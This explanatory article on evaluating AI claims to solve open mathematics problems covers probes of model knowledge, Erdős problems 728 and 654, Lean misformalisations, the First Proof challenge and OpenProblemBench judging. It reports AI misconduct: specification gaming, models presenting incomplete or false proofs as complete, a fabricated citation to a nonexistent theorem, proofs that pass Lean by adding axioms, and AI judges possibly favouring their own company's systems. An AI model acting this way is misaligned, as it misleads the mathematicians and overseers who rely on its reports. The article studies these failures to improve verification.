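The study used 313 ordinary mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked essential information or contained two contradictory conditions. For example, one altered problem is to count the license plates that have two different letters, with the added condition that the two letters are the same. These altered problems are unsolvable as stated, which is different from being open.

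For each of seven open-weight models, Xiros and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its response. They call the first "knowledge" and the second "verbalization". On the license plate problem, the knowledge probe for Llama 3.1 8B indicated "unsolvable" but the verbalization probe indicated "solvable", and the model answered 1,170.

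The knowledge probes scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the verbalization probes between 0.83 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Xiros and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the models abstained more often. On unsolvable problems, only the verbalization probe's output changed in 27 to 55 percent of cases, and only the knowledge probe's in 8 to 13 percent. The hint seems to have mainly changed what the models would write.

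"Knowledge" is a strong word for this, because the probe learned from the correct labels. It shows that the hidden states contain information about solvability, not that the model uses it. Xiros and colleagues tested whether it does by pushing the hidden states in the direction that a probe associates with "unsolvable". A strong push made one small Qwen model abandon up to about 80 percent of the solvable problems, but pushing worked well when they did it only where the knowledge probe already indicated a flaw. In the Llama and Gemma models they tried, pushing had no detectable effect on how often the model abstained.

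*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested reasoning models by interrupting them partway through their traces and asking for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had repeated itself until it ran out of space, it correctly answered "I don't know" when interrupted earlier. The models could often explain what was wrong with the question, though the prompt for this told them that it was unanswerable.

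These results make it plausible that a model could also contain information about whether a problem is open without reporting it. But a careful reader can find the flaw in the license plate problem from the text alone. The odd covering problem has no such flaw, and whether it is open depends on what mathematicians have published. A probe for open status would need solved problems as controls, and even then it might learn to detect famous problems instead of open ones.

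## Finding answers to an altered question

A correct proof can still leave the question open if it proves a different statement. Son and colleagues read traces by hand and found an altered question in at most 4 in 100. The share can be much higher among answers that pass a check for correctness. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems and obtained 63 technically correct answers, but 50 of these answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.

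### The usual changes

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is simple enough to illustrate all the common alterations. Each reply below is true, but none settles the conjecture.

| Change | Reply |
|---|---|
| An added hypothesis | If n is even and n − 3 is prime, then n is the sum of two primes. |
| A special case | Every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes. |
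| "For all" turned into "there exists" | Infinitely many even numbers are sums of two primes. |
| A weaker bound | Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of at most six primes. |
| A literal reading that makes the problem trivial | "Every even number is the sum of two primes" is false, because 2 is not. |

Some of these are worthless. The added hypothesis makes n equal to 3 plus a prime, and adding each prime to itself proves the "infinitely many" version. But the result about six primes is a serious theorem, so an altered question is not always easy.

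An added hypothesis and a special case both restrict what the proof covers, but an added hypothesis is usually harder to spot because it can appear halfway through the proof with the words "we may assume".

The literal reading depends on the problem being stated carelessly. If a website leaves out "greater than 2", a model that answers "no" has correctly answered the question as written. This resembles specification gaming, in which a model follows the literal wording of a task but doesn't fulfill its purpose. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found specification gaming in every model they tested.

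### Erdős problem 728 and its missing bound

Problem 728 on the Erdős site goes back to a 1975 paper and concerns factorials (5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The question is how far a + b can exceed n if a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. For example, when a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, a + b exceeds n by 2, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

The site's version of the question was roughly whether, given positive constants ε and C, there are integers a, b and n such that a and b are both greater than εn, a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, and a+b−n is greater than C log n.

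The question is trivial if read literally. If b = n, then a+b−n is just a, and both products equal a!·n!, so one divides the other whatever a is. Setting a = n as well makes a+b−n equal to n, which is greater than C log n once n is large enough. The answer is therefore "yes" for every ε below 1, but this solution adds nothing to what is known about factorials.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, and includes a corrected version with an upper bound:

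For every sufficiently small ε > 0, every C > 0 and every C′ > C, there are positive integers a, b and n such that a and b are greater than εn, a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, and C log n < a+b−n < C′ log n.

The upper bound rules out the trick for large n. With b = n, the number a must be greater than εn but less than C′ log n, and εn eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The trick can still work for small n. For example, if ε = 0.01, C = 1 and C′ = 2, then a = 3 and b = n = 10 meet every condition, since log 10 is about 2.3.

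The corrected version is still a real problem because it fixes ε first and must then hold for every C and C′, including very small ones. For example, if ε = 0.01 and C′ = 0.02, then εn is greater than C′ log n for every n, so b = n never works.

If someone writes the quantifiers in the opposite order, so that ε only has to be small compared with C and C′, the trick always works. Once n is large enough for some integer a to lie between C log n and C′ log n, it is enough to set b = n and take any ε below a/n. The reordering turns a research problem into one with a two-line solution, even though the conditions themselves are the same.

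The words "sufficiently small" matter too. If ε were 0.6, a + b would have to exceed n by more than 0.2n. No n could then satisfy the upper bound when C′ is small, so the corrected statement would be false.

An AI-generated proof of the intended version, described by Sothanaphan (2026) in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, avoids the case b = n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that b is half of n and a+b−n is k. It then remains to show that the binomial coefficient "m+k choose k" divides "2m choose m". In the example above, m = 3 and k = 2, and 10 divides 20. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. The proof considers the integers m between some large M and 2M and counts those that could fail, either because they produce too few carries for some small prime or because a high power of a small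 prime divides one of m+1, …, m+k. There are too few of these to fill the range, so some m works.

### Two answers in three days

The first AI answer to Erdős problem 728 settled a different version of it. Kevin Barreto, who operated the AI systems, announced the answer on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had used it to produce a Lean proof. But the site's wording of the problem was vague, and it was unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős had intended. People on the site's forum discussed what the problem ought to be and agreed that Barreto had a partial result.

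On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof of that version. Barreto explained that no human had supplied a mathematical idea in between, as some people had first thought. The people on the forum had contributed a clear statement of the question.

Both answers came with a Lean proof, so Lean could not show which of them answered the question. Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously after feedback on the first attempt, and said the solution met the spirit of the problem as the site's community had reconstructed it. Erdős died in 1996 and cannot confirm the reconstruction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the documentation page for the Lean statement, states only that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit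 it was intended".

The bad wording also affects how much credit the proof deserves. Tao later noted that the methods of an older paper by Carl Pomerance also solve the problem. He added that the AI systems were the first to address it explicitly partly because the original wording had allowed trivial solutions. Liu describes the problem as open but minor.

### Fifty correct answers to the wrong questions

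Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia in the first days of December 2025 on all 700 problems then listed as open on the Erdős site. It returned only the answers that its verifier, a component that checks proofs written in ordinary language, marked as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, filtered these answers first. Specialists then examined the 27 strongest candidates.

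| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 gradable answers, 63 (31.5 percent) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5 percent) answered the question as intended. Someone who checked only the proofs would have counted nearly five times as many successes.

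Five of the 13 appeared to be new. Aletheia solved problems 652 and 1051 completely and answered one part each of problems 654, 935 and 1040. The other eight already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found proofs for three of them (397, 659 and 1089), and people later discovered earlier ones. It identified the published solutions to the other five (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105).

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that even five is an upper limit, because more old solutions may turn up. The count was once nine, and Liu, writing in November 2026, puts it at four. The specialists thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise.

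Most of the 50 misdirected answers resulted from an ambiguous term. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining values at pairs of numbers that add up to n, or at pairs that multiply to n. The Erdős site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. Other problem statements were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Better prompts would probably have prevented some of these answers, so the study does not show how often a model changes a question that is clear.

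Filtering also partly explains the high share of altered questions among the correct answers. Misreading a problem often makes it easy, and a correct proof of something easy has a good chance of passing a verifier, while most attempts at the intended problems fail. A filter that tests only correctness therefore tends to collect misreadings. Stronger systems should solve more of the intended problems, so the share has probably changed since 2025.

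In problem 1040, about the areas of regions defined by polynomials, Aletheia answered the first of two questions correctly. For the second, it relied on a published theorem that needs assumptions the problem doesn't make. This is an ordinary case of adding a hypothesis to the question, and Feng and colleagues rejected that part of the answer.

Problem 654 is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of them must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample that puts half the points on the vertical axis, at powers of 3 and their negatives, and the other half on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives. Every point on one axis is equally far from x and −x on the other, so many distances coincide and no point has more than about 3n/4 different ones.

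That fully answers the question on the site. But in two earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, and half the points in this counterexample lie on one line. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that case too, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues counted the answer as partial, which seems fair.

Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75, a non-trivial question about infinite graphs, as the site stated it. The site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but the paper misstated the problem. Erdős had stated it correctly in two other places, and the team learned of the discrepancy only after consulting outside experts. Although a suspiciously easy solution is a good reason to reread the question, the question can also be wrong when the solution is difficult.

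Feng and colleagues spent the most time and effort finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. They had expected the hard part to be checking the proofs.

### When Lean checks the wrong statement

To produce a Lean proof, someone must first translate the question into Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking the proof from checking the translation. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A separate review is needed to check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

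A formal statement that does not match the intended one is called a misformalisation. The contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 of them, and sort them into six types:

| Type of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | In problem 1054, a misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it. |
| Semantic | 103 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial the coefficient 0 for every power above its degree, so no polynomial qualified. |
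| Misrepresentation | 140 | The question in problem 944 is whether certain graphs exist. The Lean version fixed the set of points before the words "there exists". |
| Implicit convention | 23 | Ben Green posed a problem with large N in mind. The Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. |
| Reporting | 15 | In problem 918, one source has "at most" a certain infinite number of colours, and another has exactly that number. |
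| Mathematical | 1 | Problem 728 had no upper bound. |

In the first three types, which make up 87 percent of the total, the original statement was accurate and the translation into Lean was wrong. In the other three, the source itself had an omission or a mistake. These may be more common than the table suggests, because a Lean expert can fix a bracket without knowing the field but may not know what Erdős meant by a graph problem. The table also counts only errors that somebody has found and fixed.

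Misformalising a problem does not always make it easier. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard, and four could not be proved as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a model could get credit for proving less.

Even when only three in 100 open problems have been weakened in formalisation, a model that attempts thousands will solve those first. This seems to happen in practice. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its system for finding Lean proofs, on the whole collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find misformalisations. So if a Lean proof of a long-open conjecture appears unexpectedly, it makes sense to read the formal statement before the proof.

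Careful preparation can reduce the risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) is a benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, at least some of which are probably misformalised, according to its documentation. The documentation also describes an earlier project in which an AI system resolved 44 conjectures from the same encyclopedia, and a human who reviewed all 44 found no misformalisation. Gemini had first selected 500 problems that seemed suitable for automated proof, which may have removed many of the doubtful ones.

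It also helps if someone writes the formal statement before anyone has a proof, because the writer then has no proof to fit it to. When OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, it used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation and imports, so nobody could suspect it of adjusting the question to fit its answer. The older statement could still have been wrong.

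### When it is right to narrow the question

When a problem is too hard to solve in general, mathematicians often narrow it to a special case, and sometimes the method extends to the full problem. This is fine as long as they state the restriction, as Balister and colleagues did by putting "square-free moduli" in their title.

Formal Conjectures encourages this by listing variants of a problem as separate statements. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, is that for every size divisible by 4 there is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The collection can list individual sizes beside the general statement, so anyone who settles one size has a precisely stated result to claim.

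Some problems come with official alternatives. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize statement. It covers fluids under an outside force, which the statement explicitly allows. A reader who compared the proof only with the popular version of the problem, whether the equations can break down, might think that OpenAI had changed the problem by adding the force.

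A partial result can be useful without being a special case. For example, a model might prove that a conjecture implies a famous unproven one, such as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would often accept that as the final answer for now, because it explains why nobody should expect an easy proof. *OEIS Open* gives no credit for such a result because the benchmark accepts only a proof or a disproof. That rule is reasonable for an automatic test, but a model that followed it in conversation would withhold the most useful thing it had found.

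Stating the restriction does not make the result new or important. In problem 935, Aletheia correctly answered one of three questions with an argument that experts already knew well. A good partial result therefore includes what remains open and, if possible, why the method does not settle the rest.

### Comparing the theorem with the question

The easiest way to find an altered question is to compare two short statements before reading the proof. The following procedure is based on the errors described above.

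1. Write out the question in full, with its definitions, and look up the original source. If the author posed the problem more than once, compare the versions. This would have exposed the missing conditions in problems 654 and 75.
2. Write out the theorem that the last line of the proof establishes. The model's opening summary may promise more.
3. Compare the objects and definitions. Check whether zero counts as a natural number, whether "graph" includes infinite graphs, and which convention each ambiguous term follows.
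4. Compare the hypotheses one by one, and search the proof for "assume", "suppose" and "without loss of generality". If the theorem has a hypothesis that the proof never uses, delete it. A Lean proof of problem 124 survived an unintended hypothesis in this way.
5. Compare the quantifiers in order. For each "there exists", note which quantities are already fixed at that point.
6. Compare the conclusions, including the bounds and whether an inequality is strict.
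7. Look for a trivial solution to the question as written. Try 0, 1, equal values and very large values. In problem 728, b = n takes a minute to find.

For a Lean proof, the comparison has to include every definition that the statement uses. Subtraction is a common source of error because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. In problem 728, the expression (a+b−n)! would become 0! = 1 whenever a + b was smaller than n. The lower bound on a+b−n excludes this case, so the convention doesn't change the problem's meaning here.

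A change to the question matters only if the answer no longer settles the original, and this depends on whether the model offers a proof or a counterexample. A proof may assume less than the question allows, but a counterexample must satisfy every condition in the question. Suppose the model drops the word "distinct" from the odd covering problem. A proof that no covering system has all its moduli odd, repeated or not, would settle the original problem, though no such proof can exist because the three classes modulo 3 are a counterexample. An example with repeated moduli would not settle the original problem.

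Here is the comparison for the final proof of problem 728, using the theorem as Sothanaphan states it:

| Part | Corrected question | Theorem | Is the theorem enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Every sufficiently small ε > 0 | Every ε between 0 and 1/2 | Yes |
| Constants | Every C > 0 and every C′ > C | The same | Yes |
| Existence | At least one triple a, b, n | Infinitely many triples | Yes, it is stronger |
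| Lower limit on a and b | Greater than εn | At least εn | Not quite |
| Upper limit on a and b | None stated | At most (1−ε)n | Yes, it is stronger |
| Divisibility | a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)! | The same | Yes |
| Size of a+b−n | Between C log n and C′ log n | The same | Yes |

The upper limit on a and b rules out b = n, even for small n. Only the lower limit is weaker than required, because the theorem allows a or b to equal εn. Applying the theorem with a slightly larger ε fixes this, since both numbers are then strictly greater than the original εn.

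## Judging a claim that the problem is solved

Even when a theorem matches the question exactly, its proof can be wrong. Without an answer key, a computer program, specialists or other AI models have to check the proof. These methods differ greatly in the resources they need and in how many wrong proofs they let through.

### Certificates and Lean proofs

The easiest claims to check come with a certificate, an object that settles the question regardless of the argument behind it. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an example from July 2026, when Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that a function built from polynomials has an inverse, also built from polynomials, whenever its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample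 in three dimensions consists of three polynomials. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points give the same result, which proves that the function has no inverse.

Counterexamples are a minority of answers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 among the 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of the others are general proofs, which can be checked with similar certainty if they are written in Lean.

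It is not enough that Lean accepts the file, however. An author can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, or add axioms, which are statements that Lean takes for granted. A model could add the axiom that no odd covering system exists and then "prove" the Erdős–Selfridge conjecture in one line. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service for Lean proofs that guards against such tricks in four steps:

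1. It rebuilds the original statement in a fresh project.
2. It confirms that the submitted file has not changed the statement.
3. It rejects any file that contains "sorry" or a non-standard axiom.
4. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again.

Sometimes an author has an understandable reason for using "sorry", such as when the proof relies on a published theorem that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. The graders in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) counted such proofs as partial solutions. This seems right, because models often misquote theorems, and a proof that assumes a misquoted theorem may be worthless.

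A Lean check cannot show that the formal statement matches the original problem or that the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made both points about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. A Lean check also cannot show that a proof is new, so it would not have prevented the false Erdős announcement of October 2025. The solutions GPT-5 had found were real but already published.

Checking a Lean proof takes little effort, but producing one can be expensive. Besides their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts at the same 68 Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model settled five problems. It proved problem 126 in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 each, but problem 571 only once in three attempts, which cost $617 and took 41 hours. Repeated attempts are safe with Lean because it rejects a wrong proof however often the model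 tries, whereas more attempts make a fallible judge more likely to accept one.

OpenAI's October release shows how much still depends on other kinds of checking. The company claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent, but only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Announcements often leave out how many problems a model attempted, and Tao complained in a lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom that "successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions amount to about 6 percent of them.

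### What AI teams claimed and what experts accepted

Many proofs are written only in ordinary mathematical prose, so a specialist has to read them. The First Proof challenge offers the best evidence on how specialists judge AI proofs, because the people who set the problems had unpublished solutions.

In the first batch, in February 2026, the models were far too confident. The organisers tried some of the models and got a confident proof for each of the ten problems, but only two proofs were correct (Howlett, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026). People who checked the models' work before claiming anything did better. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, the company reduced the number to five because it now believed that its proof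 for problem 2 was wrong (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). A small academic team claimed two solutions and marked them "under audit" (Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*).

Nobody formally graded the first batch of problems, and *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced it, warned readers not to treat it as a benchmark. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later told the Washington Post that AI had solved "somewhere around six to eight" of the problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

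The second batch was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and hid the systems' names from the referees. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions, and each submission received two or three reports. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee trusted any mathematician in the field to fix it without a further check.

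| System | Passed | Failed | Failed but openly incomplete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 9 | 2 | about $1,014 |

The fourth column counts failed submissions that clearly admitted to being incomplete, according to the editors' summaries. The true numbers may be higher, because the summaries don't always mention it. A fifth submission, from Momus, began by calling itself partial and then continued as if it were complete. (Technical faults disrupted Momus's runs, and another cost ProofCouncil its answer to problem 6.)

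Replies to Problem 5 ranged from a correct proof to a flawed one presented as complete. The question was whether a certain randomly driven equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, and its approach, which differed from the human solution, impressed the referees. The UCLA system listed conditions that would be sufficient but acknowledged that it had not verified them. Momus submitted an explicitly partial solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but it misquoted a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as one that holds everywhere, and that difference was the point at issue. The editors noted that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the error.

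Nobody solved problem 4. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated very clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil ran mostly on the same model, so the model was evidently capable of an honest answer, but ProofCouncil spent $951 on the problem and ChatGPT about $10. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT also instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have made it less likely to admit failure.

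A false proof sometimes relies on a lemma that contains an open problem. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for extremely small p, and the editors passed a submission from ProofCouncil that settled the question for other values. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer for every p up to 1/3 on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers it cited. A slightly weaker version of one of these lemmas is an open conjecture.

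The referees noticed that in such failures the systems tended to prove routine steps in meticulous detail and then pass over the hardest one with a phrase like "standard arguments" or an irrelevant citation. A reader who samples a few pages could easily think the proof is sound. Referees also noticed problems that a Lean check would miss, such as a correct solution to problem 2 that followed a published paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it.

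But experts do not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referee reports to build a test for AI judges, leaving out one error-ridden system and every proof on which the referees disagreed. Disagreement removed nearly half of the other three systems' proofs, leaving only 16. Expert review is also slow and hard to organise, since every problem needs its own specialists. Thirty specialists met for two days to review the second batch.

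A failed submission in the second batch could receive the same verdict, "reject", whether it admitted its gaps or hid them. Jiang and colleagues explain that in the third batch, in October 2026, a wrong solution could score below zero for correctness, while a system that submitted nothing or admitted that its result was only partial scored exactly zero. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems, and three of the five it did submit counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra got seven right, and a new version of ProofCouncil got nine.

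First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, including the five that Siege declined. By declining them, Siege saved referees some work but may have missed a few solutions. Because the problems and scoring changed, comparing the two batches does not reliably measure improvement, although the price of an attempt clearly fell. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total.

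### Four AI judges and 82 open problems

For OpenProblemBench, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues collected one answer from each of seven AI systems to each of the 82 problems, 574 in total. Assigning two or three human referees to each answer would have required far too many expert reports, well over a thousand. Four AI models judged all the answers instead, producing 2,296 reviews.

The systems had up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access. Their answers were supposed to distinguish proved results from conditional ones, guesses and remaining gaps. Each judge listed what the problem required, checked the decisive steps and could repeat calculations, but was not allowed to fill in a missing lemma. It then chose one of three verdicts:

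- "Solved" means that the submission establishes everything the problem requires.
- "Partial" means that it establishes at least one relevant result beyond what the problem statement supplied, but leaves some requirements open.
- "Unsolved" means that it establishes no such result.

Judges also graded each partial result as trivial (such as an easy special case), nontrivial (such as an improved bound) or a breakthrough (overcoming a central obstacle).

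One of the problems concerns networks in which every point has d connections. Linus Pauling proposed an estimate of the number of ways to put an arrow on each connection so that every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. The question is whether the estimate's error per point, on a logarithmic scale, approaches zero as d grows, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does, but only for networks that are not too large compared with d. Kimi-K3 reduced the question for one family of networks to another estimate, which it could not prove. GPT-6-Astra found a bound on the error that depends only on d, and all four judges called the problem solved.

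The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved:

| System | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
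| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

GPT-6-Astra ranked first with every judge, including those from rival companies, so its lead is probably real. Its solve rate is much less certain, at 11.0 to 18.3 percent depending on the judge. Eight of its solutions passed all four judges, and another seven passed at least one. The order of the other systems means little. When Li and colleagues reran Qwen3.8-Max in different software, it solved five problems instead of seven, which could easily be chance.

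GPT-5.6-Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts, or 73 percent, to the two OpenAI systems, one of which was GPT-5.6-Sol itself. The other judges gave those two systems 37 to 42 percent of theirs. This could be favouritism. Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that models given simple judging instructions overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. But GPT-5.6-Sol may have caught errors in the other systems' work that the other judges missed. Only experts could settle this, and Li and colleagues recommend that experts review a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer.

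The verdict was "solved" in 149 reviews, "partial" in 2,095 and "unsolved" in only 44, while the other eight reached no verdict. Because "partial" covers 91 percent of cases, it isn't very informative by itself. The judges also graded the partial results, rating 768 trivial, 1,252 nontrivial and 75 breakthroughs.

### Three common overclaims

The judges also recorded whether each submission overclaimed. Some records lack a clear yes or no, so the percentages below cover only the submissions with a definite finding. For three of the judges, these made up at least 94 percent of every system's submissions, but for GPT-5.6-Sol they sometimes made up less than a third.

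| System | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Definite findings by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 70 of 82 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 76 of 82 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40% | 73% | 66% | 46% | 82 of 82 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16% | 72% | 71% | 32% | 25 of 82 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20% | 74% | 68% | 53% | 30 of 82 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 93% | 77% | 30% | 82 of 82 |
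| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37% | 82% | 57% | 100% | 18 of 82 |

The 100 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the least reliable number in the table. GPT-5.6-Sol reached a definite finding on only 18 of the 82 submissions and found an overclaim in all 18. Depending on the other 64, the true rate by GPT-5.6-Sol's standards could be anywhere from 22 to 100 percent.

The judges disagreed so much that no system has a single overclaim rate. GLM-5.3's rate was 16 percent when Kimi-K3 judged its submissions and 72 percent when GLM-5.3 judged them itself, so it was evidently not lenient towards its own work. But every judge found overclaims in at most 10 percent of the submissions from the two OpenAI systems and in at least 16 percent of those from every other system. GPT-5.6-Sol found more overclaims in the OpenAI submissions than any other judge did, so it does not appear to have favoured them.

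These rates include submissions that present the problem as still open but overstate what one of their lemmas proves, so they are not rates of false claims of resolution. Li and colleagues describe three typical kinds of overclaim.

A model may state a conditional result as if it were unconditional. For example, it might show that no odd covering system exists if the overlaps between classes are always larger than a certain amount, and then leave that condition out of its conclusion. The condition may be as hard to prove as the original problem.

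A model may also check finitely many cases and claim a result for infinitely many. For example, a computer-checked proof rules out odd covering systems in which the least common multiple of the moduli is 10,000 or less, but it doesn't cover larger values. On a problem about classifying a family of algebras, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran exact searches in finite number systems. The results supported a plausible rule, but none of the models could prove it in general. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handled this well by labelling the missing step a conjecture.

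The last kind of error is leaving out an exceptional case. For example, the claim that ax = b always has exactly one solution, x = b/a, fails when a is 0. In the problem about algebras, the exceptions included number systems in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. GPT-6-Astra found that a quantity it had used to tell algebras apart loses information in those systems, and replaced it with another.

A judge can look for all three by listing every case the problem covers and checking that the proof handles each one. This is easier than following a long proof line by line, which may be why it suits AI judges. But this check will not catch a subtle error in a calculation.

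### What it means when two judges agree

The "unverifiable" verdicts discussed earlier were part of a wider test, in which Son and colleagues asked two AI judges whether the reasoning in 1,000 traces was correct. The judges had no reference solutions:

| Verdict | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Partially correct | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| Incorrect | 65.5% | 84.2% |
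| Unverifiable | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Both judges gave a valid verdict on 994 of the traces. They agreed that 628 were incorrect and that 25 were correct. Much of the agreement on incorrect traces would be expected by chance, because both judges called most traces incorrect. If they had assigned their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 548 incorrect traces and only one or two correct ones. The agreement on 25 correct traces therefore shows that the judges were responding to something in the traces.

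The two judges each marked about 4 percent of the traces correct, but they partly disagreed about which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed only 25 of the 43 traces that Claude Fable 5.1 had marked correct. The rates are close mainly because both are near zero. On traces from an easier collection of mathematics problems, the judges' rates were much further apart, at 92 and 78 percent.

The 25 traces are also not solutions to 25 open problems. The judges had to decide whether the approach was sound and would lead to a correct answer, and they were told to favour an unfinished trace on the right track over a finished one built on a false premise. Some of the problems already had known solutions.

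Two judges that agree may both have made the same mistake. OpenProblemBench contains a similar example involving computer programs. Kimi-K3 wrote a program for a counting problem on surfaces and compared its results with those of a second, brute-force program. The results matched because both programs used the same wrong convention. The error was discovered only when somebody tested the results against an independent identity. Two AI judges trained on similar texts could likewise accept the same false lemma.

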